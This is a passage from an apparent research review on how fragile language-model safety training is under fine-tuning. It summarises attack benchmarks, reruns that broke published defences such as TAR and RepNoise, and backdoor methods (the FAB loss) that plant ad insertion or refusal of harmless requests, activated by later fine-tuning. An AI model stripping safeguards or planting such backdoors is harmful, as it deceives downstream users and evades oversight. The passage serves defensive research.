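Hossain and colleagues scored the attacked models' answers with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with a scoring scheme that runs from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and a reply that complies scores higher the more specific and convincing it is. They used two judges, a general language model following written criteria and a smaller model trained to reproduce such scores. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average score after malicious attacks was 0.85 with one judge and 0.76 with the other. For Qwen3-4B, it was 0.76 and 0.62. The main comparisons between models came out the same way with both judges, but scores from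 studies that used different judges can't be compared.

A check on capability is just as necessary, because an attack can stop a model from refusing by damaging its general abilities. When Hossain and colleagues looked only for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B that full fine-tuning could produce, its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies with requests but would be little use to a criminal. A low harmfulness score can also be mistaken for durability. After attack, the smallest Qwen3 base model scored 0.76 and the 8-billion-weight one scored 0.84. They refused about equally often, but the smaller model wrote worse answers.

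### Published results that did not survive small changes

In 2024 two defences appeared to withstand extensive harmful fine-tuning. RepNoise trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful material into noise. Its developers reported that a defended Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during the defender's training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. Its developers tested it with 28 attack set-ups and reported that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

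Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran these tests on the released models. The original RepNoise code presented the training examples in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues changed only the order, shuffling the examples and running each attack five times with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the shuffling). At two learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. They also repeated three of the TAR attacks five times each. The defended model started at about 25% on WMDP-Bio, and each attack raised its score above 60% in at least one run. The published figures fell within the range of the reruns, so the developers had reported their results correctly but had not run the attacks often enough.

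If an attack works in one run out of five, a single run will fail 80% of the time, and five runs will all fail 33% of the time. Five failures in a row are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate as high as 45%. An attacker loses little by trying again, so the best run matters more for security than the average one.

Other equally small changes made the attacks more consistent. One was replacing the defenders' own training code with a widely used library. Another was raising the learning rate more slowly in the attack on TAR, over 100 steps instead of 30, and later tapering it off. Qi and colleagues found that TAR's gradients were very large in the first few steps, which probably changed the weights so much that the attack ruined the model. With smaller first steps, the loss fell smoothly and the knowledge came back. If that explanation is right, much of TAR's protection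 depended on the attacker raising the learning rate too quickly.

TAR's developers had themselves found that LoRA largely broke the defence. But their main table reported the mean over 28 attacks, only two of which used LoRA. Twenty were variations on fine-tuning with the same biology data, so the mean also depended on how many variants of each kind of attack the developers included.

Some failures appeared without any attack. The first released version of TAR scored near chance on WMDP-Bio in the standard question format. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's ordinary chat format and took its answers from its full replies, it scored above 45%. A second version corrected this but was damaged in ways that a test of hazardous knowledge alone would have missed. It often replied to harmless biology questions with nonsense, and it scored 4.8% on a test of school mathematics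 where the undefended model scored 74.4%.

### How much of a score is luck?

Random variation also matters in harmless training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general question-and-answer datasets, each with 14,624 pairs and no safety-related questions. They repeated every run with five random seeds and saved the model after each of five passes over the data. Including those from a control experiment, they tested 150 versions on 440 harmful requests.

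Fine-tuning increased compliance with harmful requests for every combination of model and data, so chance does not explain the erosion of safety, but its size was less certain. After four passes over one dataset, Llama's attack success rate was 73% or 82% depending on the seed. That gap, the widest observed, amounts to about 40 requests. Scores also varied between repeated tests of the same model, because the model chose its words partly at random, and they generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. Increasing that randomness made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

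If two companies each fine-tune a different model once and find success rates of 75% and 80%, they have learned very little about which model is more susceptible. In a control experiment, Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. The resulting model was far less harmful than the one trained on human-written answers, so the content or style of the data caused most of the harm, rather than the fine-tuning process itself. A fair comparison needs the same data and several seeds for each model.

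### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to replace hand-picked attacks with a search. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with built-in defences. For each model and each of eight fine-tuning attacks, a program tried 40 settings, using earlier results to choose later ones. It varied the learning rate over three orders of magnitude, the length of the attack from 16 to 1,024 steps, and the format of the prompts. A ninth attack doesn't change the weights but searches for artificial inputs that draw out harmful replies. It was run with one fixed setting because each run takes seven or eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. Each model therefore went through 321 runs.

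These are the highest scores within the 10% limit on lost general ability, averaged over the 21 models, for the six malicious fine-tuning attacks:

| Attack | What the model trains on | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning | Harmful answers framed as educational | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | Harmful answers | 0.82 |
| LoRA | Harmful answers | 0.81 |
| Backdoor jailbreak-tuning | Harmful answers tied to a fixed phrase | 0.79 |
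| Multilingual | Harmful answers in French | 0.76 |
| Style-modulation jailbreak-tuning | Harmful answers in a neutral framing | 0.76 |

The first attack in the table was the most damaging for 14 of the 21 models. The two harmless fine-tuning attacks also raised harmfulness, with little loss of ability. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74, and the undefended models with seven or eight billion weights all reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights found no evidence that larger models are more resistant.

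The rankings between models are less clear-cut. Qwen3 models with further training after pretraining tended to end up less harmful than their base versions, but the order was reversed for Llama 3 models, apparently because the instruction-tuned versions wrote better harmful answers once they complied.

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences, applied each to three models, and found that they helped little. Four of the seven left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.1, and the models still became harmful. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. How well a defence called Booster works depends on the attack. Against a deliberately weak one, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, a carefully tuned version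 of Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07.

Two limits of the search suggest that the real worst case is somewhat worse than the published one. First, the search looked for the most harmful settings and applied the capability limit only afterwards, so some of the 40 trials may have tested settings that ruined the model. Second, the data were fixed, and in a side experiment with LoRA, increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best score from about 0.63 to about 0.7.

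TamperBench also doesn't record recovery time, so two models that both end at 0.88 look equally susceptible even if one reached that value in 16 steps and the other in 1,000.

### Following the attack as it proceeds

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, test the model every 100 steps of a 500-step attack. At step $t$ they measure safety $S(t)$, which is one minus accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and capability $C(t)$, the mean accuracy on three general tests. Their score adds up the product of the two over the attack:

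$$\mathrm{TRI} = \int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt.$$

The published scores are below 1 and are effectively averages over the length of the attack. A model whose safety behaviour lasts 400 steps scores higher than one whose safety behaviour fails at step 50, even if both end in the same state. Multiplying safety by capability at each step also prevents a model from scoring well by being capable early and safe only later.

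Of 11 models, Phi-3-Mini came first with 0.358. A Llama 3 model with a defence called latent adversarial training scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316. With only 100 questions per test and different base models, that difference is too small to show that the defence helped. TAR came last because it had lost most of its general ability, although it kept hazardous answers rare. The score also combines safety and capability, so it doesn't show which of them changed. A capable model can score well without resisting the attack, and most of the 11 had never had hazardous knowledge removed, so the attack had nothing to recover. Separate curves for safety and capability, with the step at which safety crosses a stated threshold, would be more informative.

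### Worst-case tests by developers

A developer deciding whether to release a model may care more about how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it than about how many steps that would take. Wallace and colleagues studied this danger for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it answers to copy.

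Rewarding compliance reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% and preserved the model's score on difficult science questions. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training in biology with access to a web browser, the retrained model scored above the 20% baseline for human experts, but it still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

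Training the model to hack changed little. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so training had no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from poor general skills, such as managing time and tools. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level challenges.

A failed attack is better evidence of safety when more resources went into it, but Wallace and colleagues list several ways a real attacker might do better than they did. Their datasets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not retrain the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. They also compared the retrained gpt-oss with rival open models that they had not retrained, which understates what the rivals could do.

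Such tests are rare. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that open-weight developers were thoroughly testing their models with the safeguards removed, and Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier exception, gpt-oss. In November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* called worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before release, but developers do not have to follow this recommendation.

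### What an attack can establish

Suppose testers try attacks $\mathcal{A}_1, \dots, \mathcal{A}_n$ from the whole family $\mathfrak{A}$ available to an adversary. Then

$$\inf_{\mathcal{A}\in\mathfrak{A}}\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A}) \;\le\; \min_{1\le i\le n}\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A}_i).$$

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the effort needed to retrain the safety behaviour away. If one attack succeeds in 50 steps, the fastest attack takes at most 50. Failed attacks don't give a lower bound, however many are tried. If they all fail, the upper bound stays large, but an untried attack could still succeed in ten steps.

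Che and colleagues attacked their best TAR model with at most 50 steps of fine-tuning, and its score on WMDP-Bio never rose above 36%. Qi and colleagues trained the public version of TAR for 1,000 steps, and its score passed 60%. The two models may not be identical, but the first result alone would have given little reason to expect the second.

This problem also affects comparisons between models. If the best known attack takes 50 steps on model A and 500 on model B, B may still be easier to attack with a method nobody has tried. Using the same search for both models helps only if it is equally good at finding each model's weak point. Attacks on TAR succeed more consistently when they start gently, so a search that omits this option and tries each setting only once could make TAR look more durable than it is.

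The easiest attack may not involve training at all. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used known methods that need no fine-tuning on models hardened against it, and raised attack success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, since users who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with much less effort.

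Qi and colleagues suggest making narrower claims about a safeguard's durability, like the TL-15 rating for burglar-resistant safes, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly state which attacks a model withstood, with what data, and over how many steps and seeds. Buyers could then decide whether their own adversaries are likely to stay within those limits.

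### Cost and hazard

Single attacks are cheap. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $17.42 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on one of their datasets and $37.95 to fine-tune it on the other. (The model became less harmful, presumably because of safeguards in OpenAI's service, so a test through such a service measures those safeguards as well as the model.) Testing becomes expensive when it involves searching over many attacks and repeating each one. Running each of TamperBench's 321 runs with five seeds would mean 1,605 runs per model, and a worst-case test like OpenAI's could cost as much as a well-funded attacker's whole budget.

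A successful test also leaves the tester with a capable model that no longer refuses, or that has regained dangerous knowledge. If its weights leak, attackers can use the model without having to retrain one themselves. Wallace and colleagues kept the retrained weights private and published only an outline of their methods. Testers can reduce the danger by using stand-ins for hazardous tasks, as WMDP-Bio does, but then they learn less about the hazardous tasks themselves. Che and colleagues found that success in recovering WMDP-Bio answers did not predict results well on a separate biology test from the UK AI Security Institute, after accounting for the overlap between the two tests.

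Attacking a model is hazardous even with harmless training data, because a model that regains dangerous knowledge after one training step on ordinary biology is as dangerous as one that regains it any other way. Measuring susceptibility without an attack would avoid creating such a model, but someone would still have to run some attacks to test whether the measure works.

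## Does ordinary training leave hidden differences in susceptibility?

Models trained with no hostile intent can get the same safety score and still differ widely after further training. It is less clear how much of that difference was hidden, because most experimenters matched their models on only one or two tests.

### Same starting score, different safety training

Guo and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through their developers' safety training. They gave one copy of each model extra refusal training on 256 examples and another copy about 10,000. All four copies then had an attack success rate of 0% on HEx-PHI, a standard set of harmful requests. Next, Guo and colleagues trained every weight of each copy on 100 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, two collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Five passes in batches of 20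 made 25 steps. The attack success rates were:

| Model and benign data | No extra safety training | 256 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama, after Alpaca | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama, after Dolly | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen, before | 7.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen, after Alpaca | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen, after Dolly | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |

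In all four comparisons, the copy with 10,000 safety examples ended 5 to 26 points safer than the copy with 256. Each figure averages only two seeds, so chance could explain the smaller differences. The copies with 256 examples started out safer than the models with none but always ended less safe. A developer who checked only the refusal rate would have counted those examples as an improvement.

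The ranking also depends on the attack. When Guo and colleagues replaced full fine-tuning with LoRA, the ranking of the two Qwen copies reversed: the copy with 256 examples ended at 0.1% and the other at 2.5%. The ranking of the Llama copies reversed on a different selection of 100 Alpaca examples, where they ended at 61.8% and 70.6%. But after 5,000 Alpaca examples, the copy with more safety training was safer in both families under all three training methods that Guo and colleagues tried.

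How far the weights moved may explain part of the gap. With an optimiser such as Adam, each step moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. Safety training ran at a rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, for about 65 steps on the small set and 2,500 on the large one. The benign training ran for 25 steps at $5 \times 10^{-5}$. Multiplying steps by rate gives upper limits of about 0.0013 for the small safety set, 0.05 for the large one and 0.00125 for the benign training. So the benign training could move the weights about as far as training on the small safety set could, but only a fortieth as far as training on the large one could. This rough estimate doesn't account for the direction of movement or explain why 256 examples were worse than none.

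For comparison, Guo and colleagues also taught the original models ordinary skills and then applied the same 100 Alpaca examples. Llama lost 13.5 points on the science quiz and 6.4 on recalling news stories, and Qwen lost 4.7 and 1.5. Refusals fell far more, but the training also damaged general knowledge. The Llama copy with 256 safety examples dropped from 66.5% to 52.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. With LoRA, its MMLU score didn't fall, and its attack success rate was only 24.5%, compared with 85.7% without it. Much of the collapse may therefore come from large, indiscriminate updates.

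### A fragile link between recognising harm and refusing

In Guo and colleagues' routing account, benign fine-tuning disrupts the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it in the model's last few layers. They connect this change to a local rise in curvature in those layers. The activations of the Llama copy with 10,000 safety examples provide more direct evidence. Applying a model's output layer to an earlier layer's activations shows which words are already likely at that layer. After benign fine-tuning, the signal for refusal words on harmful requests still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance words rose earlier and reached a higher level.

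They then copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one while both processed the same request. Copying the final layer restored 96.9% of refusal's earlier lead over compliance. But the final layer's activation almost fully determines the next word, so copying it would transfer the safe model's choice whatever had caused the difference. Copying earlier layers had a weaker effect, which is more informative because it suggests that the fine-tuned model's later layers override a signal that is still present.

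Ten safety examples were enough to repair the model after the 100-example attack, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example attack, which supports the same conclusion. Even without retraining, making each reply begin with an apology cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% for the Llama copy trained on 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the copy trained on 10,000. Perhaps the longer safety training left more of the refusal behaviour intact once a reply had started. Guo and colleagues report no such test on a model without safety training, so some of the effect may come from the apology alone.

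This account helps explain why refusals are fragile in general. It doesn't explain why 10,000 examples protect better than 256, since the activation experiments didn't include the copy with 256.

### A model that looked safer and wasn't

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a starker case. The experimenters removed Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusals by deleting the internal direction that carries them, then tried to make the model safe again without showing it any refusals. They trained a LoRA adapter until *probes*, small classifiers that read the model's activations, no longer detected harmful content in its replies, and they kept refitting the probes as the model changed. The resulting models almost never refused. When asked for instructions for a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Others often produced garbled text.

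On 40 harmful requests, one probe-trained model scored 0.09 on StrongREJECT, and the original Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.11. Both scored 0.62 on MMLU. The probe-trained model also withstood prompt attacks better. When the experimenters wrote the opening words of a compliant answer for each model to continue, the probe-trained model scored 0.07 on StrongREJECT and the original scored 0.59.

The experimenters then fine-tuned both models on 400 harmless conversations, using LoRA for 75 steps with three seeds. The probe-trained model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original's rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. A second probe-trained model went from 0.08 to 0.91. Two more also lost their safety, though at least one had started with a clearly worse score.

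*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* suggests that further fine-tuning may have overridden the models' safety, which came from a small adapter merged into a harmful model. The experimenters did not test this explanation. The garbled replies suggest that training on coherent conversations may instead have taught the model to answer coherently again, including when requests were harmful. One could distinguish between these explanations by giving the stripped model ordinary refusal training through an adapter of the same size and then repeating the attack.

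The ranking reverses under other attacks. When a fifth of the conversations were harmful, the original model reached 0.86 and the first probe-trained model 0.66. Deleting the refusal direction raised the original from 0.09 to 0.76, but the probe-trained model only from 0.13 to 0.17. A company planning harmless fine-tuning should therefore prefer the original, while a developer worried about the deletion attack might choose the probe-trained model.

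The original stayed stable, but Guo and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 75.4% for its successor, Llama 3.1, after a quarter as many harmless examples. The difference is probably due to the training method, because they trained every weight. When they used LoRA, the same model's attack success rate after 100 examples was 2.4%.

### Does deeper safety training revert faster?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a theory that predicts the opposite of the result for 256 and 10,000 examples. It claims that language models are *elastic*, meaning that further training tends to pull them back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining, and that the more safety training a model has had, the faster it goes back.

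Their argument starts from data compression. A model that gives a piece of text the probability $p$ can encode it in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so learning to predict text amounts to learning to compress it. Ji and colleagues treat the pretraining text $\mathcal{D}_1$, the safety data $\mathcal{D}_2$ and the later fine-tuning data $\mathcal{D}_3$ as one pool that a model of limited size has to compress. They also assume that the probabilities within each dataset follow a power law. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure, on a common scale, how poorly the model compresses the first two datasets, their theorem is

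$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad l = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_3|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|} \ll 1, \qquad k = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_1|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|} \gg 1.$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means the two sides are proportional up to constant factors. As the fine-tuning data grow, the model's fit to the safety data worsens about $k$ times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. If there is a million times as much pretraining text as safety data, $k$ is a million. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The safety dataset is smaller, so it acts like the weaker spring and stretches more under the same pull.

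The theorem compares two datasets within one model, not two models with different amounts of safety training. In the spring analogy, a larger safety dataset should act as a stiffer spring and stretch less, which agrees with Guo and colleagues. The theorem also pools the data, so it leaves out the order of training, the learning rate and the number of steps. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on the theory, attributes the faster return to a stronger restoring force on a model that has moved further from its pretrained state. That explanation is an interpretation of the experiments, so the claim depends on them.

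In the main experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training began safer, lost their safety faster and ended less safe. The same pattern appeared when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. Among Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the early drop was steeper in the larger models. It was also steeper in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

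In another experiment, Ji and colleagues tested whether training moves a model back to its earlier behaviour more easily than forward to its later behaviour. They saved three snapshots during fine-tuning and trained each on answers written by another. In all 27 comparisons, the later snapshot reached a lower loss on the earlier one's answers than the earlier snapshot did on the later one's, though in one case the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. Loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so the result may only reflect earlier snapshots writing more predictable text.

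The results of Guo and colleagues only partly fit the claim. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, their Llama models ended at 75% with no extra safety examples, 86% with 256 and 60% with 10,000. Elasticity predicts the rise from none to 256, but the fall from 256 to 10,000 is the opposite of what it predicts.

Several differences between the experiments might reconcile their results. Ji and colleagues' models started with unequal safety scores, so the scores of those with the most safety training could fall further, although that doesn't explain why they ended lower. Ji and colleagues also started from pretrained models, while Guo and colleagues added safety training to models that developers had already safety-trained. Finally, Guo and colleagues took no measurements before the end of the 100-example attack, so the copy with 10,000 safety examples might have lost its refusals faster in the first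 few steps and then levelled off.

The choice between harmful and harmless data is a less promising explanation. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, built chat models from Llama-2-7B with different numbers of safety examples and then trained them on 100 harmful ones. These are the shares of harmful requests that drew an unsafe reply:

| Safety examples | Before | After 100 harmful examples | After Alpaca |
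|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.7% | 76.3% | 56.3% |
| 5,000 | 6.7% | 66.7% | 41.3% |
| 7,774 | 3.3% | 64.0% | 32.3% |

After harmful fine-tuning, the models with more safety training lost 60 or 61 points, compared with 55 for the model with 1,000 examples. This is consistent with elasticity, but the models with more safety training still ended up safer. Hsiung and colleagues had mixed the safety examples with 52,000 ordinary conversations, which may have affected the result. So far, the evidence that more safety training leaves a model less safe in the end is mixed. Settling the question would require starting from models with equal scores and measuring them every few steps under both harmful and benign fine-tuning.

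### Traces of earlier training

The order of training can matter as well as the amount. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compared models given safety data starting at different points in pretraining. The clearest differences appeared after benign fine-tuning on mathematics. Safety was most durable when the data was introduced after about 20% of pretraining if text was generated in the ordinary way, but from the start if a safety-oriented generation method was used. The models already differed somewhat before fine-tuning, so they weren't behaviour-matched.

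Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, ran a more controlled test of whether training order has a lasting effect. He trained 20 pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started with identical weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 before 5 to 9 and the other did the reverse. Both then trained on identical batches containing all ten digits. In 16 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and came within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their activations differed by an average of 0.139 on a scale where 0 means perfect agreement. In a longer run with five pairs, the average difference was 0.190 after 50,000 shared steps, so it did not appear to fade with more training.

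After 10,000 shared steps, the networks misread about 1.4% and 1.5% of the images but disagreed on 2.7%, which means they made largely different mistakes. The paper reports no pairs of networks that learned the digits in the same order but with the examples shuffled differently, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the order of the tasks and how much would follow from any small change early in training.

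Mutlu did find a small effect on later learning. He froze the networks and trained new classifiers on their activations. With 50 labelled images per digit, classifiers built on networks trained in one order were 0.58 percentage points more accurate. With 500, the difference shrank to 0.09 points. He didn't retrain the networks themselves, and they are much smaller than language models.

For language models, the best evidence that an early choice changes later trainability concerns *weight decay*, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

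$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta'_t - \gamma_t\lambda\theta_t.$$

Here $\theta'_t$ is the result of the ordinary update, $\gamma_t$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different values of $\lambda$ and fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. Values above the usual 0.1 generally produced better results after fine-tuning, even when they made the pretrained model slightly worse. In one group of models with about 1.5 billion weights, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621 and lowered average accuracy on five ordinary tests from 61% to 60%, but the model with $\lambda = 0.3$ did noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

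Smaller weights can act like a higher learning rate, as in the rescaling examples, so a better choice of learning rate might have removed the advantage. But when Han and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay while fine-tuning one group of models, the advantage remained. That makes a uniform change of scale an unlikely explanation.

One of the 12 tasks was refusal training, and the models with stronger weight decay generally learned it better too. Han and colleagues didn't test how easily that training could be undone. A more trainable model might be easier to make safe and also easier to make unsafe, so it isn't yet clear which value of $\lambda$ a developer concerned about durability should choose.

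### How closely did the outputs match?

A shared attack success rate of 0% is a weak match, because a model that only just prefers to refuse scores the same as one that strongly prefers it, though a much smaller change would make the first comply. The Llama copy with 10,000 safety examples still complied with about 9.5% of the StrongREJECT requests, and Guo and colleagues give no corresponding figure for the copy with 256. The two copies also differed on MMLU (63.1% for the copy with 10,000 examples and 66.5% for the other) and on a set of easy science questions (72.5% and 79.7%), so more output tests might have told them apart before any attack. The Qwen copies were within two points on both MMLU and the science questions, and they ended only 5 points apart after training on Alpaca, compared with 26 for Llama.

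The probe-trained model and the original Llama had matching average harmfulness scores, but a reader could have told which replies were refusals and which gave harmful instructions.

Hsiung and colleagues compared more closely matched models. Three of their models had the same base, the same chat data and 5,000 safety examples each, and differed only in how closely the safety examples resembled the data for later fine-tuning. Before that fine-tuning, 6.7% to 7.0% of their replies to harmful requests were unsafe, and they scored 7.0 to 7.3 out of 10 for chat quality. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, 44.7% of replies were unsafe for the model whose safety examples most resembled the fine-tuning data, and 39.7% for the model whose examples least resembled it. After fine-tuning on summaries of dialogues, the figures were 39.0% and 35.7%. Differences of this size are within the variation between seeds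 that Fraser and colleagues found.

The strictest comparison comes from unlearning. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained a model that knew the material to be removed to copy a model trained only on the material to be kept. Training continued until the two models gave almost the same probability to each possible output, so they matched in how strongly they preferred an output as well as in which one they preferred. When both models were then trained on the removed material for up to 500 steps, the copy relearned it significantly faster, both with ordinary language and with arithmetic. The match was close only on the kinds of text used for the copying, so it was less exact than the match between a model and its rescaled copy. But differences in output are unlikely to explain the gap in relearning speed, and the copy had an obvious advantage because its weights had once held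 the knowledge.

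## Can a model be built to turn harmful when someone fine-tunes it on harmless data?

Ordinary training can leave hidden differences by accident, but researchers have also created them on purpose. The planted version of Llama-3.2-3B described earlier, for example, refused almost all harmful requests until someone fine-tuned it on mathematics problems.

An ordinary *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears when the model receives a special input, called a trigger. It is already active in the released model, so a tester who tried the trigger would see it. Later fine-tuning tends to weaken backdoors, so some attackers design them to last. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) plants backdoors with poisoned film reviews, then tests them after further training on clean reviews, code and mathematics. Such backdoors have to survive the user's training, whereas a fine-tuning-activated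 behaviour appears because of it.

### Earlier attacks on image models

The idea began in image recognition with the *latent backdoor*, which Yao and colleagues proposed in 2019. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (Shin and Park, 2024) explains that this attack ties a trigger pattern to the internal features of a class that the released model can't yet recognise. When a user later trains the model to recognise that class, the model starts assigning images with the pattern to that class. The attack relies on the user leaving some layers frozen. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the user retrained every layer.

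*Hibernated backdoors* (2022) work by aligning gradients. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}}$ be the loss on the user's clean data, and let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ be a loss that is low when the model misbehaves. After one small step of fine-tuning on the clean data,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}}(\theta)\big) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta).$$

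If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and a step that fits the clean data also moves the model towards misbehaving. The released model can still look normal, because $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ can start high regardless of where the gradients point.

Shin and Park (2024) use a simpler method to build *deferred backdoors*. They train an ordinary backdoor into an image classifier, then train the model to classify images with the trigger correctly, but update only some of its layers. The other layers still carry the backdoor, and the updated layers cancel its effect until fine-tuning disrupts the cancellation. Shin and Park took the idea partly from language models, whose safety training erodes in a similar way.

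In ResNet18, a common image classifier, the backdoor initially worked on 97.1% of images with the trigger. This rate fell to 0.07% after the attacker concealed the backdoor, then rose to 94.1% after fine-tuning on clean images. Before fine-tuning, even a tester who knew the trigger would have seen almost no sign of the backdoor. With a subtler trigger and a different architecture, the rate recovered to only 48.5%, and in some cases it fell below 10% when the user retrained more layers.

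### How FAB plants a behaviour in a language model

Gloaguen and colleagues call their method for language models FAB, short for finetuning-activated adversarial behaviours. It needs no trigger in the input, so the fine-tuned model can misbehave on ordinary prompts. The attacker starts from a normal model and trains it to reduce a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}(\theta, \theta_r) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\mathrm{ft}(\theta)) + \lambda_3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta + \varepsilon).$$

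The first term keeps the model's behaviour normal until someone fine-tunes it. It measures how much the model's output probabilities differ from those of a normal reference model $\theta_r$.

The second term makes the model misbehave after fine-tuning. At each step of the attack, the attacker simulates a short fine-tuning run on harmless data using a temporary copy of the model, which produces the weights $\mathrm{ft}(\theta)$. The attacker then measures how well the copy performs the planted behaviour and adjusts the original weights so that the model will perform it better after fine-tuning.

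The third term does the same for a copy with random noise $\varepsilon$ added to its weights. The attacker doesn't know what data or settings the user will choose, and the noise stands in for changes that the simulation doesn't cover.

Training a model to respond in a particular way to later training is a form of *meta-learning*. The defence TAR uses it for the opposite purpose, to preserve safety behaviour through fine-tuning, and proved brittle. Gloaguen and colleagues argue that brittleness matters less to an attacker. If thousands of people fine-tune a popular model, the attacker can do damage even if only some of the resulting models become harmful.

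Gloaguen and colleagues tested which terms matter by building versions of Llama-3.2-1B that insert advertising. After fine-tuning on medical questions, a version with all three terms advertised in 40.1% of its answers. Without the noise term the figure was 11.9%, and without the simulation it was 0.2%. Simulating only a few steps of fine-tuning also had almost no effect. The simulated data didn't have to match the user's, and when the attacker simulated training on code, mathematics or medical questions, the behaviour was weakest for users who trained on that same dataset.

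The weight on normal behaviour needs careful balancing. Gloaguen and colleagues tried to make Phi-2, another small language model, refuse harmless requests after fine-tuning. With too little weight on normal behaviour, the model already refused 95.8% of them at release. With an intermediate weight, it refused 5.0% at release and 83.4% after training on mathematics. With the highest weight, it refused 10.0% at release and 22.5% afterwards, so the attack was both weaker and easier to notice than with the intermediate weight.

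### What the planted models did

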